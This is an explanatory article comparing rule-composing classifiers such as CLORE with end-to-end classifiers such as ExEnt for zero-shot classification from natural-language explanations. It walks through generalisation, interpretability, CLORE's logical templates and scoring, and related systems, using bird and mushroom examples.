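# Classifiers that reason over explicit rules and classifiers trained end to end: how they compare in generalisation and interpretability

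## The two kinds of classifier and what is claimed for them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, to one of several categories. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on examples that people have labelled. This works well when labelled examples are plentiful, but less well when only a description of a new category is available. People handle that situation fairly easily. A birdwatcher can often identify a species they have never seen from a line or two in a field guide.

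Researchers have also built classifiers that work from descriptions, and these differ in how they use the words. A rule-composing classifier detects named attributes in the input and combines their scores through an explicit logical structure to reach a label. An opaque classifier, usually a neural network trained end to end (adjusted as a whole to make its final answers correct), has no step between input and label that a person can read. Supporters of rule-composing classifiers claim that they generalise better and that people can understand them. Each claim combines several smaller ones, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

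### One sentence, two classifiers

Han, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Classification by Logical Reasoning on Natural Language Explanations*, describe the sage thrasher, a songbird of western North America, as having "a slim straight relatively short bill, yellow eyes and a long tail". A sentence like this, which tells how to recognise a category, is an explanation. A person writes it and the classifier receives it as input, whereas in much writing on AI an explanation is something a system produces about its own answer. "Yellow eyes" and "long tail" are attributes, describable properties that several categories can share.

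A rule-composing classifier first picks the attributes out of the sentence, here the bill, eyes and tail. It then joins them into a tree of AND and OR operators. For the sage thrasher, the tree joins all three attributes with AND. An explanation that read "yellow or amber eyes" would also need an OR. The classifier scores a photograph on each attribute separately and combines the scores along the tree. Because the operator is AND, a bird with yellow eyes, a long tail and a heavy hooked bill should get a low overall score, and a person looking at the three separate scores can tell that the bill was the reason. CLORE, built by Han and colleagues, works this way.

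An opaque classifier processes the explanatory sentence as a whole. One example is ExEnt, which *CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) introduced alongside a collection of classification tasks over tables. To use it on the sage thrasher, someone would first write out the bird's features as text. ExEnt joins that text to the explanation, passes the pair through a pretrained language model and returns an entailment score, a number for how well one text follows from the other. The network may well respond correctly to eye colour and tail length, but the score doesn't show whether it does.

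Either kind of classifier can attempt zero-shot classification, which means assigning inputs to categories that had no labelled examples in training. Training must still have included the features used to describe the new category. If it contained no long tails, for example, the classifier has nothing to match the words "long tail" to. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, point out that researchers often have no access to a large pretrained network's training data, and so cannot tell whether a supposedly new word was new to it. Similarly, if a bird's description is on the web, the network may have seen it in training.

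### What "generalises better" can mean

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments in 449 papers on generalisation in language processing and found little agreement on which kind of generalisation matters. They sorted the tests into six types. Four meanings of generalisation are enough to compare rule-composing classifiers with opaque ones.

| What is new at test time | Example |
|---|---|
| The category | Training covered other birds; the test includes sage thrashers, with only the explanation to go on. |
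| The combination of known attributes | Training included yellow eyes on some birds and long tails on others, but never both on one bird. |
| The source of the inputs | Training used sharp daylight photographs; the test uses grainy stills from a nest camera. |
| The wording | Someone adds a rambling preamble and a question mark to the explanation; the right answer stays the same. |

Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is accuracy on inputs from a changed source or under changed conditions, though many authors also use the term for new combinations. Handling changed wording is part of what Hupkes and colleagues call robustness, the ability to ignore accidental patterns in the training data that are irrelevant to the task.

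New categories often involve new combinations, because a new species is usually a new mix of familiar attributes. But a category whose explanation contains a single familiar attribute is new without being a new combination. Experimenters can also keep every label familiar and make only the pairing new. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on some pairings of visual properties, such as colour and shape, and tested them on the held-out pairings.

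A gain in one of the four need not bring a gain in another. Even within a single row of the table, good results on one test may not carry over to the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) further trained two families of open language models to judge how one sentence bears logically on another, then tested them on seven other datasets built for the same sort of judgement. One model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. At regular points in training, the researchers also compared each model's accuracy on every outside dataset with what its accuracy on its home dataset (the one it was trained on) would predict, and checked whether the surpluses on two datasets rose and fell together. Sometimes they did, but sometimes they moved in opposite directions.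 The same pair of datasets could agree in one model and disagree in another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

Those models were all opaque and did only one task, so we can't infer from the result how a rule-composing classifier would behave. But the result does mean we can't assume that a model with one good OOD score will do well on other OOD tests. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) also cautions that a model's advantage under some shift in the data may vanish when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger. For example, a classifier that copes with grainy stills could fail on slightly grainier ones.

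### What "interpretable" can mean

In the plainest sense, a classifier is interpretable if a person can read its rule. A person can read "short straight bill AND yellow eyes AND long tail" as a rule, but not a table of ten thousand weights.

In a stricter sense, a classifier is interpretable only if the rule it shows is the one it actually uses, a property known as faithfulness. A readable rule can be unfaithful. Suppose a network labels a bird from the sagebrush in the background, while a separate program prints a plausible sentence about the bird's bill. The sentence is clear, but it doesn't describe how the network chose the label.

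Interpretability can also mean that a person can change the classifier's answer by correcting one of its steps, which researchers call an intervention. If a branch hides the tail and the detector gives "long tail" a low score, a person who knows the tail is long can raise the score, and the classifier recomputes the label. Concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts and then predict the label from those, also allow interventions. A correction does not always change the label. If the rule joins the tail and bill conditions with AND, raising the tail score leaves the label unchanged while the bill score is still low.

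Han and colleagues call CLORE interpretable in two senses. The logical structure shows how the system has parsed the explanation, and the matches between attributes and input serve as reasons for the decision. Neither sense requires that a user be able to correct the system. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a position paper on systems that join neural networks to explicit logic, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) do count users' ability to correct errors in the traces as a benefit. They add that an explicit rule describes the logical computation faithfully but doesn't show how the neural part arrived at its symbols. For the sage thrasher, the system may accurately display a high score for "yellow eyes" even though that score came from a patch of yellow grass.

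### Two expectations about explicit structure

One argument for rules is that a classifier can learn attributes separately instead of learning every combination of them. Ten bill shapes, six eye colours and five tail lengths make 300 possible birds, but a classifier needs only 21 detectors to recognise the attributes separately. Han and colleagues argue that once a system has learned what "yellow eyes" look like, it can reuse that knowledge for any new category whose explanation mentions them. The alternative is to collect examples of every combination, and even enormous datasets do not come close. Uselis and colleagues tabulated adjectives against nouns in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images, and found that most of the cells were empty and that even ordinary pairings such as "tiny seat" hardly occur.

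There is some experimental evidence that reusable parts improve generalisation. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports results on semantic parsing, the conversion of sentences into formal statements of their meaning, for sentences with new structures. Networks trained end to end reach about 40% accuracy, while a parser that combines a neural network with hand-written rules of composition reaches 70.8%. However, experts wrote those rules for a domain where grammar supplies the structure, and bird descriptions are more loosely structured. Marra and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, still present better generalisation from reusable parts as a hypothesis, with encouraging results so far "in structured settings" such as sorting and multi-digit addition.

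The opposing expectation has two strands. One is that a fixed structure throws information away. For example, iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, has a fuller version of the sage thrasher description, in which the tail is long "although not as long as that of other thrashers". A tree of AND and OR over separate attributes has no obvious place for that comparison. The comparison matters because Bendire's thrasher, a relative from the deserts of the American Southwest, also has yellow eyes, and its tail is longer than the sage thrasher's, according to Cornell Lab's *Sage Thrasher Similar Species Comparison*. A good "long tail" detector would therefore score the wrong bird higher. Under the rule, only the bill, which is longer and more curved in Bendire's thrasher, separates the two. The Cornell page also contrasts the sage thrasher's streaked breast with the faint spots of its relative,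 a difference the one-sentence explanation leaves out. An opaque network trained on labelled photographs of both birds could learn to use the streaks without anyone mentioning them. Marra and colleagues grant that wrong or overly restrictive constraints can make a system worse.

The other claim is that large networks learn to compose without built-in structure. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this with multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. They made families of artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, then trained networks on some combinations and tested them on the rest. With sixteen modules and up to three in each task, a network that received the task as a verbal instruction handled the withheld combinations essentially perfectly. The researchers could recover which modules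 a task used from the network's internal activity with a linear calculation, so something like separate parts had formed inside it. They also proved that a network able to handle every combination need only grow in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising the combinations requires exponential growth.

Their result holds only if the training tasks cover the space of combinations well enough, and much of the disagreement is about this condition. A network cannot generalise to combinations that include a module it never saw in training, and it generally cannot generalise to new combinations involving modules it saw only with each other. Uselis and colleagues found much the same with images. Their networks were near perfect on familiar pairings and far worse on new ones. Even with four times as many images of the *same* pairings, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on new pairings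 than on familiar ones. A wider variety of pairings did help, and once training covered more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the remainder passed 90% on most of the datasets. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, found that increasing network size from 1 million to 25 million parameters made no noticeable difference on new combinations. Those networks are small by present standards, and the amount of training data stayed fixed, so this is weak evidence against Redhardt and colleagues.

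*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. It studies chains of simple operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Different chains sometimes compute the same thing, so a test chain that looks new may be equivalent to one in the training data. When the researchers removed these equivalent chains, the performance of networks trained only on final outputs dropped to near zero. In the bird example, this overlap would be like training on "yellow eyes and a long tail" and testing on "a long tail and yellow eyes", which states the same rule in a different order. Some of the reported successes of end-to-end networks probably rest on such overlaps.

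Pruthi and colleagues also trained networks to output every intermediate result, but this did not fully solve the problem. These networks also got worse when operations appeared in positions, or beside neighbours, that were rare in training. They are not rule-composing classifiers, since a neural network still carries out each step, but the finding suggests that separating a task into visible steps does not by itself make the steps reusable. On this evidence, rules are most promising where training covers few of the possible combinations and the explanation contains nearly everything that matters.

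### A difference of architecture

Many classifiers that compose rules also learn from data. Han and colleagues trained CLORE on labelled examples by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its error, starting from RoBERTa, the same pretrained language model that ExEnt uses. Training shapes both CLORE's choice of attributes and its choice of tree. Gradients don't have to pass through the logical part of a classifier, and Marra and colleagues list several methods that train the neural part while treating the logic as a black box. The 2026 paper on SLOG goes further and replaces the hand-written rules of composition with a learned structured component.

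Training end to end may suit even structured systems. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) separates learning to tie symbols to the right features of the input (grounding) from learning to reason with them. Grounding was necessary but not sufficient for handling new combinations, and a model trained end to end on both grounding and reasoning did significantly better than models trained on either alone.

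The two kinds of classifier differ in the path from input to label. A rule-composing classifier computes every label by combining scores for named attributes through a logical structure. The detectors that produce those scores are usually neural networks, and their internal workings are as opaque as ExEnt's.

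## How a classifier turns an explanation into a rule

CLORE has to learn from other categories which phrases in an explanation are attributes and how they fit together. Han and colleagues say roughly 100 to 1,000 explanations are available for this, which is very few for learning to parse English. CLORE therefore fills in a structure from a short fixed list instead of building a new one for each sentence.

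### Finding the attributes

CLORE first passes the explanation through RoBERTa, a language model. RoBERTa turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers, and also produces one vector for the whole sentence. A token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so "long" has a different vector in "a long tail" than in "a long bill".

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then marks candidate attributes. A GRU is a small network that works in steps and carries a memory from each step to the next. Here the memory starts as the sentence vector. At each step the GRU gives every token an attention weight, and the weighted sum of the token vectors becomes the vector for one attribute: w = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the vector of token i and aᵢ is its weight at that step. The experimenter sets the maximum number of steps, T, typically to 3.

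If the weights at the second step are 0.5 on "yellow", 0.4 on "eyes" and 0.1 spread over everything else, the attribute vector is mostly a blend of "yellow" and "eyes". A person who inspects the weights would call the attribute "yellow eyes", but CLORE doesn't use that name. It computes only with the vector, which can also contain information about neighbouring words that got no weight.

The memory allows the second step to select a phrase that the first did not, but the formulas don't require this. If two steps select the same phrase, the rule repeats one attribute and may leave out another.

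### Choosing a structure

A separate multilayer perceptron takes the sentence vector and assigns a probability to each template. A template is a logical structure with empty slots A, B and C, which are filled by the attributes from the GRU's first, second and third steps. With T = 3, there are seven templates. In the table, ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR, and a, b and c are the scores of the three attributes.

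| Template | A description with this structure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | a long tail | a |
| A ∧ B | yellow eyes and a long tail | min(a, b) |
| A ∨ B | yellow or amber eyes | max(a, b) |
| A ∧ B ∧ C | a short bill, yellow eyes and a long tail | min(a, b, c) |
| A ∨ B ∨ C | yellow, amber or orange eyes | max(a, b, c) |
| (A ∧ B) ∨ C | yellow eyes and a long tail, or a white wing bar | max(min(a, b), c) |
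| (A ∨ B) ∧ C | yellow or amber eyes, and a long tail | min(max(a, b), c) |

If a template has fewer than three slots, CLORE ignores the leftover attributes. The slots are also in a fixed order, so for "a long tail, and yellow or amber eyes", the GRU has to mark the eye colours first and the tail last, because the template list contains (A ∨ B) ∧ C but not A ∧ (B ∨ C).

The list is short only because T is small. Four attributes would give 17 templates by the same count, and five would give 41. The sage thrasher sentence just fits if "slim straight relatively short bill" counts as a single attribute.

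None of the seven templates contains NOT, so a higher attribute score can raise a category's score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Yet people also define categories by what they lack. In *CLUES*, the benchmark that supplied CLORE's table tasks, about 16% of the explanations for real-world tasks contain negations. CLORE cannot invert the score for "low", but it can sometimes handle "not low" by treating it as one attribute, with a vector that may end up close to the one for "high".

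Apart from negation, CLORE's list matches the benchmark well. *CLUES* also contains artificial tasks generated from rules of five known forms: a single condition, two conditions joined by AND, two joined by OR, and the two nested forms that mix the operators. CLORE's list includes all five.

CLORE keeps the whole probability distribution over templates instead of picking the most likely one, so that gradient descent can train it. If it picked one template, a small change in the network's parameters would usually leave the choice unchanged, and gradient descent would get no signal about how to adjust them. With a distribution, a slightly higher probability on a better template gives a slightly better score. The drawback is that the most likely template, which a person would naturally display as the rule, is only part of what the system computed.

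### Matching the attributes and combining the scores

CLORE also turns the thing it has to classify into a list of vectors, x₁ to x_K. For a table, it first writes the row out as text, with each column name followed by its value, and RoBERTa encodes that text. For a photograph, a vision network supplies the vectors. The score of an attribute with vector w on an input X is

sim(X, w) = max over k of cos(x_k, w).

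The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Taking the maximum means an attribute needs to match well in only one place, so "yellow eyes" can match the bird's eyes without also matching its feet.

CLORE relates the explanation to the input only by comparing these vectors. This suits attributes such as colours but seems awkward for numbers. One explanation in the benchmark describes liver patients as an "age group above 40". CLORE has no "greater than" operator, so the vector for "above 40" has to be close to the vectors for 41, 65 and 80 but not to the vector for 39.

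The system then combines the attribute scores up through each template, taking the minimum of two scores at an AND and the maximum at an OR. In one example from Han and colleagues, the explanation is "Cars with higher safety and capacity are highly acceptable for resale". CLORE marked "with higher safety" and "and capacity" as the attributes and joined them with AND. For a car with high safety and room for four, the attributes scored 0.58 and 0.65, so the AND scored 0.58.

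Han and colleagues call this probabilistic reasoning, but the minimum is the highest probability that all the attributes could be present together. If three attributes are present with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the chance that all three are present is between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on how the attributes are correlated, and about 0.43 if they are independent. The minimum gives 0.6. Using it means that CLORE doesn't penalise rules merely for being long, as multiplying would. But when an AND template is wrong about a training example, training corrects only the lowest-scoring attribute through that template, because small changes in the others don't change the minimum.

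The score for the whole explanation, s, is the average of the template scores, weighted by the template probabilities. Let A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and suppose that the template network gives 0.7 to A ∧ B ∧ C, 0.2 to A ∧ B and 0.1 to (A ∧ B) ∨ C. The three templates score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, so

s = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.66.

A reader who saw only the most likely rule would have expected 0.6. The difference is small here, but it grows as the template network's prediction of the structure becomes less certain.

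### Certainty, and several explanations at once

Some explanations are firmer than others. A bird that "always" has yellow eyes gives better evidence than one that "sometimes" does. CLORE has a further multilayer perceptron, which computes a certainty value c from the sentence vector, and the system rescales the score to

s′ = σ(c · logit(s)).

The logit of s is ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ converts log-odds back into a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the log-odds by c raises the odds to the power c. In the example, a score of 0.66 means odds of about 1.94 to 1. With c = 2, the odds become about 3.77 to 1 and the score rises to 0.79. With c = 0.5, the odds become about 1.39 to 1 and the score falls to 0.58.

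Below 0.5, high certainty instead pushes the score towards 0. An explanation with high certainty therefore counts strongly for its category when it fits and strongly against it when it doesn't, while a very vague one gives a score near 0.5 whatever the input.

CLORE has no built-in definitions of the quantifiers and learns c only through its effect on the labels. Han and colleagues averaged the learned values over explanations containing words such as "usually", "likely" and "always", and got averages between 1.66 and 4.39. All of these averages sharpen the score, whereas c = 0.5 in the example softens it. They correlated only weakly, at 0.271, with the probabilities experts had assigned to the same words, so c is at best a rough measure of what the quantifier means.

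The logit is defined only for numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but a cosine can be negative, and Han and colleagues do not say how CLORE converts one into the other. A likely candidate is the method in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system for answering questions about pictures and which Han and colleagues cite for their use of the minimum. This method subtracts a constant γ from the cosine, divides the result by a second constant τ and applies σ, which gives roughly σ((cos − γ)/τ). With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.88 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.27.

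If CLORE does something similar for each attribute, and one template has all the probability, the logit undoes the σ and the final score is σ(c(m − γ)/τ), where m is the cosine of the attribute that decides the template's score. A larger certainty value c then makes the system respond more sharply to whether m is above or below the threshold γ. With several templates, the score no longer has this simple form, and it also depends on whether the conversion comes before or after the averaging, which someone rebuilding CLORE from the paper alone would have to guess.

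Most categories have more than one explanation. CLORE scores each explanation separately, gives the category the highest of those scores, and predicts the category that scores highest. Taking the maximum acts as another OR, so the full rule for a category can be much larger than any single template. This works well when the explanations cover different cases, such as the adult male, the female and the juvenile of a species, because no bird will fit all three. It works less well when the explanations are partial clues that should be weighed together, because a single careless explanation that fits almost anything can give its category the highest score.

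### How ExEnt uses the same explanations

ExEnt, the main competing model, starts from a version of the language model RoBERTa that had been tuned on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each explanation paired with a row of the table, it returns three raw scores, for entailment (e), contradiction (k) and neutrality (n).

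These scores describe the relation between two texts, so ExEnt converts them into scores for labels. If the explanation assigns a label, as in "a mushroom is poisonous if it has pungent odor", ExEnt gives e to that label, splits k equally among the other labels, and splits n among all the labels. If the explanation rules a label out, ExEnt swaps e and k. It then averages the label scores over all the explanations for the task and turns the averages into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total.

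Two explanations from *CLUES* show how this works when the evidence conflicts. The first, written by a crowdworker, is "Mushrooms with pungent or foul odors are poisonous", and the second is "Mostly edible if the stalk-surface-above-ring is smooth". One poisonous mushroom in the data has a pungent odour and a smooth stalk. Suppose ExEnt returns e = 4, k = −2 and n = 0 for the first explanation, and e = 2, k = −1 and n = 1 for the second.

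| | Poisonous | Edible |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 4 | −2 |
| Second explanation | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The softmax turns a lead of 1.5 into a probability of about 82% for "poisonous". The neutral score n does not affect this probability, because ExEnt adds the same share of n to every label and a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two labels, each explanation in effect counts as a vote of size e − k. An explanation that has nothing to do with the mushroom therefore still affects the result unless e and k are equal.

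CLORE would use certainty to settle the same conflict. Suppose that both explanations fit the mushroom with a score of 0.9, and that the first has a certainty of 3, while "mostly" lowers the second's to 2. The scaled scores are 0.999 for "poisonous" and 0.988 for "edible", so CLORE would choose "poisonous". Unlike in ExEnt, an explanation for one category doesn't count against the other.

ExEnt is thus partly structured. It processes the explanations one at a time, and a person can see how each one changed the label scores. It also depends on annotations of which label each explanation mentions and whether the explanation assigns that label or rules it out. The researchers made these annotations by hand for the real-world tasks, and a program extracted them for the artificial tasks. The annotations let ExEnt handle a sentence such as "If safety is high, then the car will not be unacceptable",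 for which CLORE's templates have no operator.

ExEnt does not show how it processes an individual explanation. If it gives the wrong answer for a foul-smelling mushroom, the three scores don't show whether it missed the odour or handled the "or" incorrectly.

Because ExEnt processes the explanation and the table together, the words of the explanation can interact with the table's contents before the network computes a score. ExEnt could therefore in principle learn to compare 65 with 40, a benefit that CLORE gives up. When the researchers shuffled the column names in the artificial tasks, so that names and values no longer belonged together, ExEnt's accuracy was 41.6%, about the same as guessing (42.2%). This suggests that the network relies on which value goes with which column, and not just on the explanation's wording, although the test doesn't identify the rule it applies to the values.

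ExEnt is slow because it needs a separate pass through the network for every pairing of an explanation with an input. Training on one batch of real-world examples took 12 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds for a RoBERTa baseline that did not use the explanations. CLORE's attribute vectors depend only on the explanation, so a user could compute them once and reuse them for every input.

### Two simpler versions for comparison

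CLORE and ExEnt differ in many ways, so a gap in accuracy between them would not show which difference mattered. Han and colleagues therefore built two simpler classifiers. CLORE-plain still finds attributes and scores them, but it ignores the logical structure and adds the scores. RoBERTa-sim has no attributes. It encodes the explanation and the input with RoBERTa and uses the cosine between the two encodings as the score.

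| Classifier | What it compares with the input | How it combines the parts of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CLORE | Up to T attributes | Minimum and maximum, over weighted templates |
| CLORE-plain | The same kind of attributes | Addition |
| RoBERTa-sim | The whole explanation, as one vector | No separate parts |
| ExEnt | The whole explanation, processed jointly with the input | Inside the network |

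When scores are added, a strong attribute can make up for a weak one. A bird that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the sage thrasher's three attributes has the same total, 2.3, as one that scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3 because it has the wrong bill, so CLORE-plain cannot separate them. Under A ∧ B ∧ C, the first bird scores 0.6 and the second 0.3. Where CLORE beats CLORE-plain, as it does on the table tasks, the obvious explanation is this difference in how they combine scores.

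The comparison with ExEnt is less controlled. ExEnt was trained on MNLI and had hand-marked labels, both of which should help it. CLORE used certainty values and took the highest-scoring explanation, whereas ExEnt took the average, and neither difference has much to do with logic within a sentence. Testing ExEnt with the maximum, or CLORE with the average, would help separate the effects.

Someone repeating the work may also be unsure which language model to use. The paper names RoBERTa, trained for 30 rounds at a learning rate of 0.00003. The commands for the table tasks in Glaciohound's *CLORE*, the system's public code repository, load BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, and train it for 15 rounds at a learning rate of 0.00001. Running those commands unchanged tests a somewhat different classifier from the one in the paper, and one that no longer shares its language model with ExEnt.

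### Earlier systems that parsed explanations

In 2017, well before CLORE, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell built a system that parsed explanations of categories, such as types of email, into logical forms. According to *Teach me how to Label* (2021), these forms served as features in a linear classifier, which learns a weight for each feature and adds up the results. Each parsed explanation was therefore only one input among others, and the classifier needed labelled examples to learn the weights. In 2018, the same three researchers used quantifiers such as "usually" to learn classifiers without labelled examples. Han and colleagues compared CLORE's certainty values with the expert probabilities from that work.

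In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) describe BabbleLabble, a system that uses parsed explanations to label data. A person labels an example and explains why, for instance that two people in a news story are married because "her husband" is within three words of the second name. A parser with about 200 hand-written rule templates turns the explanation into small programs that can label other examples. A filter removes programs that mislabel the example they came from, are redundant, or give every example the same label. The remaining programs label a large amount of unlabelled text, and an ordinary classifier trains on those labels.

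BabbleLabble's grammar is far richer than CLORE's seven templates, with NOT, numerical comparisons, counting and distances between words. But the researchers had to write it, after collecting 500 sample explanations to find out which expressions people use. The filter also needs a labelled example for every explanation, which a zero-shot classifier doesn't have.

The approach greatly reduced the labelling needed. On the task of spotting married couples, 30 explanations gave an F1 of 50.1, while 3,000 plain labels gave 41.8 and 10,000 gave 55.0. F1 is a score out of 100 that reflects how well a classifier finds true cases and avoids false ones. Using the parsed explanations to label data also scored 9.5 points higher than using them as features, as the 2017 system did.

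Two of their other findings bear on whether a rule should make the final decision, as it does in CLORE. Averaged over three tasks, the classifier trained on the programs' labels scored 4.3 points higher than the combined programs did when they classified the test examples directly. Hancock and colleagues attribute this to useful signals in the text that no explanation had mentioned. This supports the worry that a rule discards information, at least when there is plenty of unlabelled data to recover it from. They also found that when the parser produced a program slightly different from the correct one, the incorrect program was more accurate 57% of the time, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a system has parsed its explanations correctly.

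CLORE's closest predecessor is the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, and CLORE probably takes its conversion of cosines from it. Mao and colleagues trained the earlier system on computer-generated pictures of simple solids, paired with questions such as "What is the shape of the red object?" and their answers. The system parses each question into a short program and runs it on vectors for the objects in the picture. As in CLORE, learned vectors represent concepts such as "red" and "cube", and the system uses cosines to determine whether an object has them. It learned to classify colours and shapes with about 99% accuracy without labels for either.

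It is stricter than CLORE about whether attributes belong to the same object. A separate detector first finds the objects, and the program keeps a probability for each one as it runs. If a question asks for a red cube, a single object has to be both red and a cube. CLORE takes the best match for each attribute separately, so in a photograph of two birds it could find the yellow eyes on one and the long tail on the other.

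The two systems also learn to parse differently. The Concept Learner generates a program of any length and learns by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when the program leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues found it essential to begin with easy questions and work up to hard ones. They had 20 questions for each of 5,000 pictures, whereas Han and colleagues had 344 explanations for the table tasks. With so few sentences, it is much more realistic to train a parser that only has to choose among seven templates.

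## Theory: when explicit composition should help and when it cannot

The theoretical case for rule-composing classifiers starts with the number of possible attribute combinations. Suppose birds vary in ten attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour, and each attribute has four possible values. A classifier with one detector per value needs 40 detectors, but the values define 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Collecting 100 examples of every combination would take about 105 million photographs. Collecting 100 examples of every value would take only 400 if the values were evenly spread, because each photograph shows a value for all ten attributes and so helps train ten detectors.

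### What the saving depends on

The attributes must determine the label. If two species agree on all ten attributes, no rule over those attributes can separate them, and the classifier will be right about half the time on an even mix of the two, however good its detectors are. The one-sentence explanation of the sage thrasher loses information in this way by leaving out the bird's streaked breast.

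The rule also has to be right. With three yes-or-no attributes, "A and B and C" and "A or B or C" give different answers for six of the eight possible combinations. A classifier that uses one rule in place of the other will misclassify birds with those six combinations, even if its attribute detectors are perfect.

Finally, the detectors have to stay accurate in new combinations. The 400 photographs cover at most 400 of the million combinations, so nearly every combination in later use will be new. The image experiments by Uselis and colleagues test this premise quite directly, because their networks had a separate output for each attribute. In one test each attribute had three values, and training included two of the three possible partners for each value. Accuracy at recognising a handwritten digit fell by about 78% when the digit appeared in a colour it had not had in training, so the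 digit output had evidently learned something about digits in particular colours. The drop was smaller for other attributes, at 17% for the colour of an object and only 3% for the orientation of a shape.

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) argues that combining the outputs of several smaller networks, or modules, does not guarantee that each module specialises in its own part of the task. Modular networks can generalise better when their modules do match the parts of the task. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes a way to align the modules with the true parts before training on the task begins. The resulting networks generalised better than ordinary ones and could classify combinations of image classes that were absent from training.

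### How mistakes add up

A rule that combines several attributes can go wrong through an error in any of their detectors. If three detectors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. For ten detectors the figure is 35%. A change in the data can therefore reduce a rule's accuracy more than that of any one detector. If the accuracy of each of three detectors falls from 99% to 90%, the chance that all three are right falls from 97% to 73%.

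This differs from the classifier's accuracy. A sage thrasher has all three attributes in its explanation, so an AND accepts it only if all three detectors are right, and misses 27% of sage thrashers. But a bird with the right eyes and tail and the wrong bill is accepted only if the bill detector fails while the other two work, which happens about 8% of the time. A long AND mostly errs by rejecting birds it should accept, and a long OR mostly errs by accepting birds it should reject.

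Detectors' errors are also unlikely to be independent. A blurred photograph may cause every detector to err at once, which is less harmful overall than three errors on three different photographs. If three detectors are each right 90% of the time, the chance that all are right ranges from 70%, if their errors never coincide, to 90%, if they always do.

CLORE takes the minimum of the attribute scores at an AND, where a probabilistic system that assumed independence would multiply them. Taking the minimum does not change the 73%. If a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the minimum is a yes only when every attribute is, so one detector that wrongly gives a no still makes the rule fail. Multiplying is stricter, because three scores of 0.75, each a yes, give a product of 0.42, which is a no.

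Small errors in the scores affect their minimum less than their product. If ten scores should all be 1 and each is 0.05 too low, the minimum is 0.95 but the product is about 0.60. The error in the minimum is never larger than the largest error in any single score, however long the rule.

A single large error has a different effect. Suppose a branch hides a sage thrasher's tail, and the classifier compares two species whose explanations each contain three attributes.

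| Species | Attribute scores | Minimum | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.162 | 2.0 |
| A wrong one | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 1.2 |

The minimum picks the wrong species because it discards the two strong matches. The product and the sum both pick the right one. So the minimum suits detectors that are all slightly inaccurate, but is a poor choice for detectors that are usually excellent and occasionally fail completely. An opaque classifier has no fixed way of combining evidence, so it can learn to let several good cues outweigh a bad one if that reduces its training error.

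### Exactness at inference

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, propose that a system generalises to an input outside its training data only if the representation it uses for that input is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree on every admissible input by construction. A fitted approximation matches the process only where it was constrained by the training data.

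Suppose a small neural network with the common ReLU activation learns x² well from values of x between −3 and 3. Its output is made of straight segments, so beyond 3 it continues along a line close to 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, while the formula x² remains correct outside the training range. If the function being learned is itself made of straight segments, as the absolute value of x is, the same kind of network can extrapolate almost perfectly.

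An exact system can give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, because a correct calculation of a probability can be exact. A neural network is still a fitted approximation even if someone rounds its output to yes or no. The criterion applies only to what a system uses when it makes a prediction, not to how it learns.

Most real systems mix exact and fitted parts. Rocha and colleagues propose a propagation rule for these systems, which says that a result is subject to the limits of every fitted part used to compute it. They tested the rule on a quantity that depends only on the distance from a central point. One group of networks calculated the distance exactly, then used a fitted network to get from the distance to the result. The exact step protected these networks against new angles, with an error of 0.046 at angles absent from training and 0.049 on familiar data. It did not help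 at unfamiliar distances, which the fitted network still had to handle. The error there was 4.88, compared with 2.42 for networks with no exact part.

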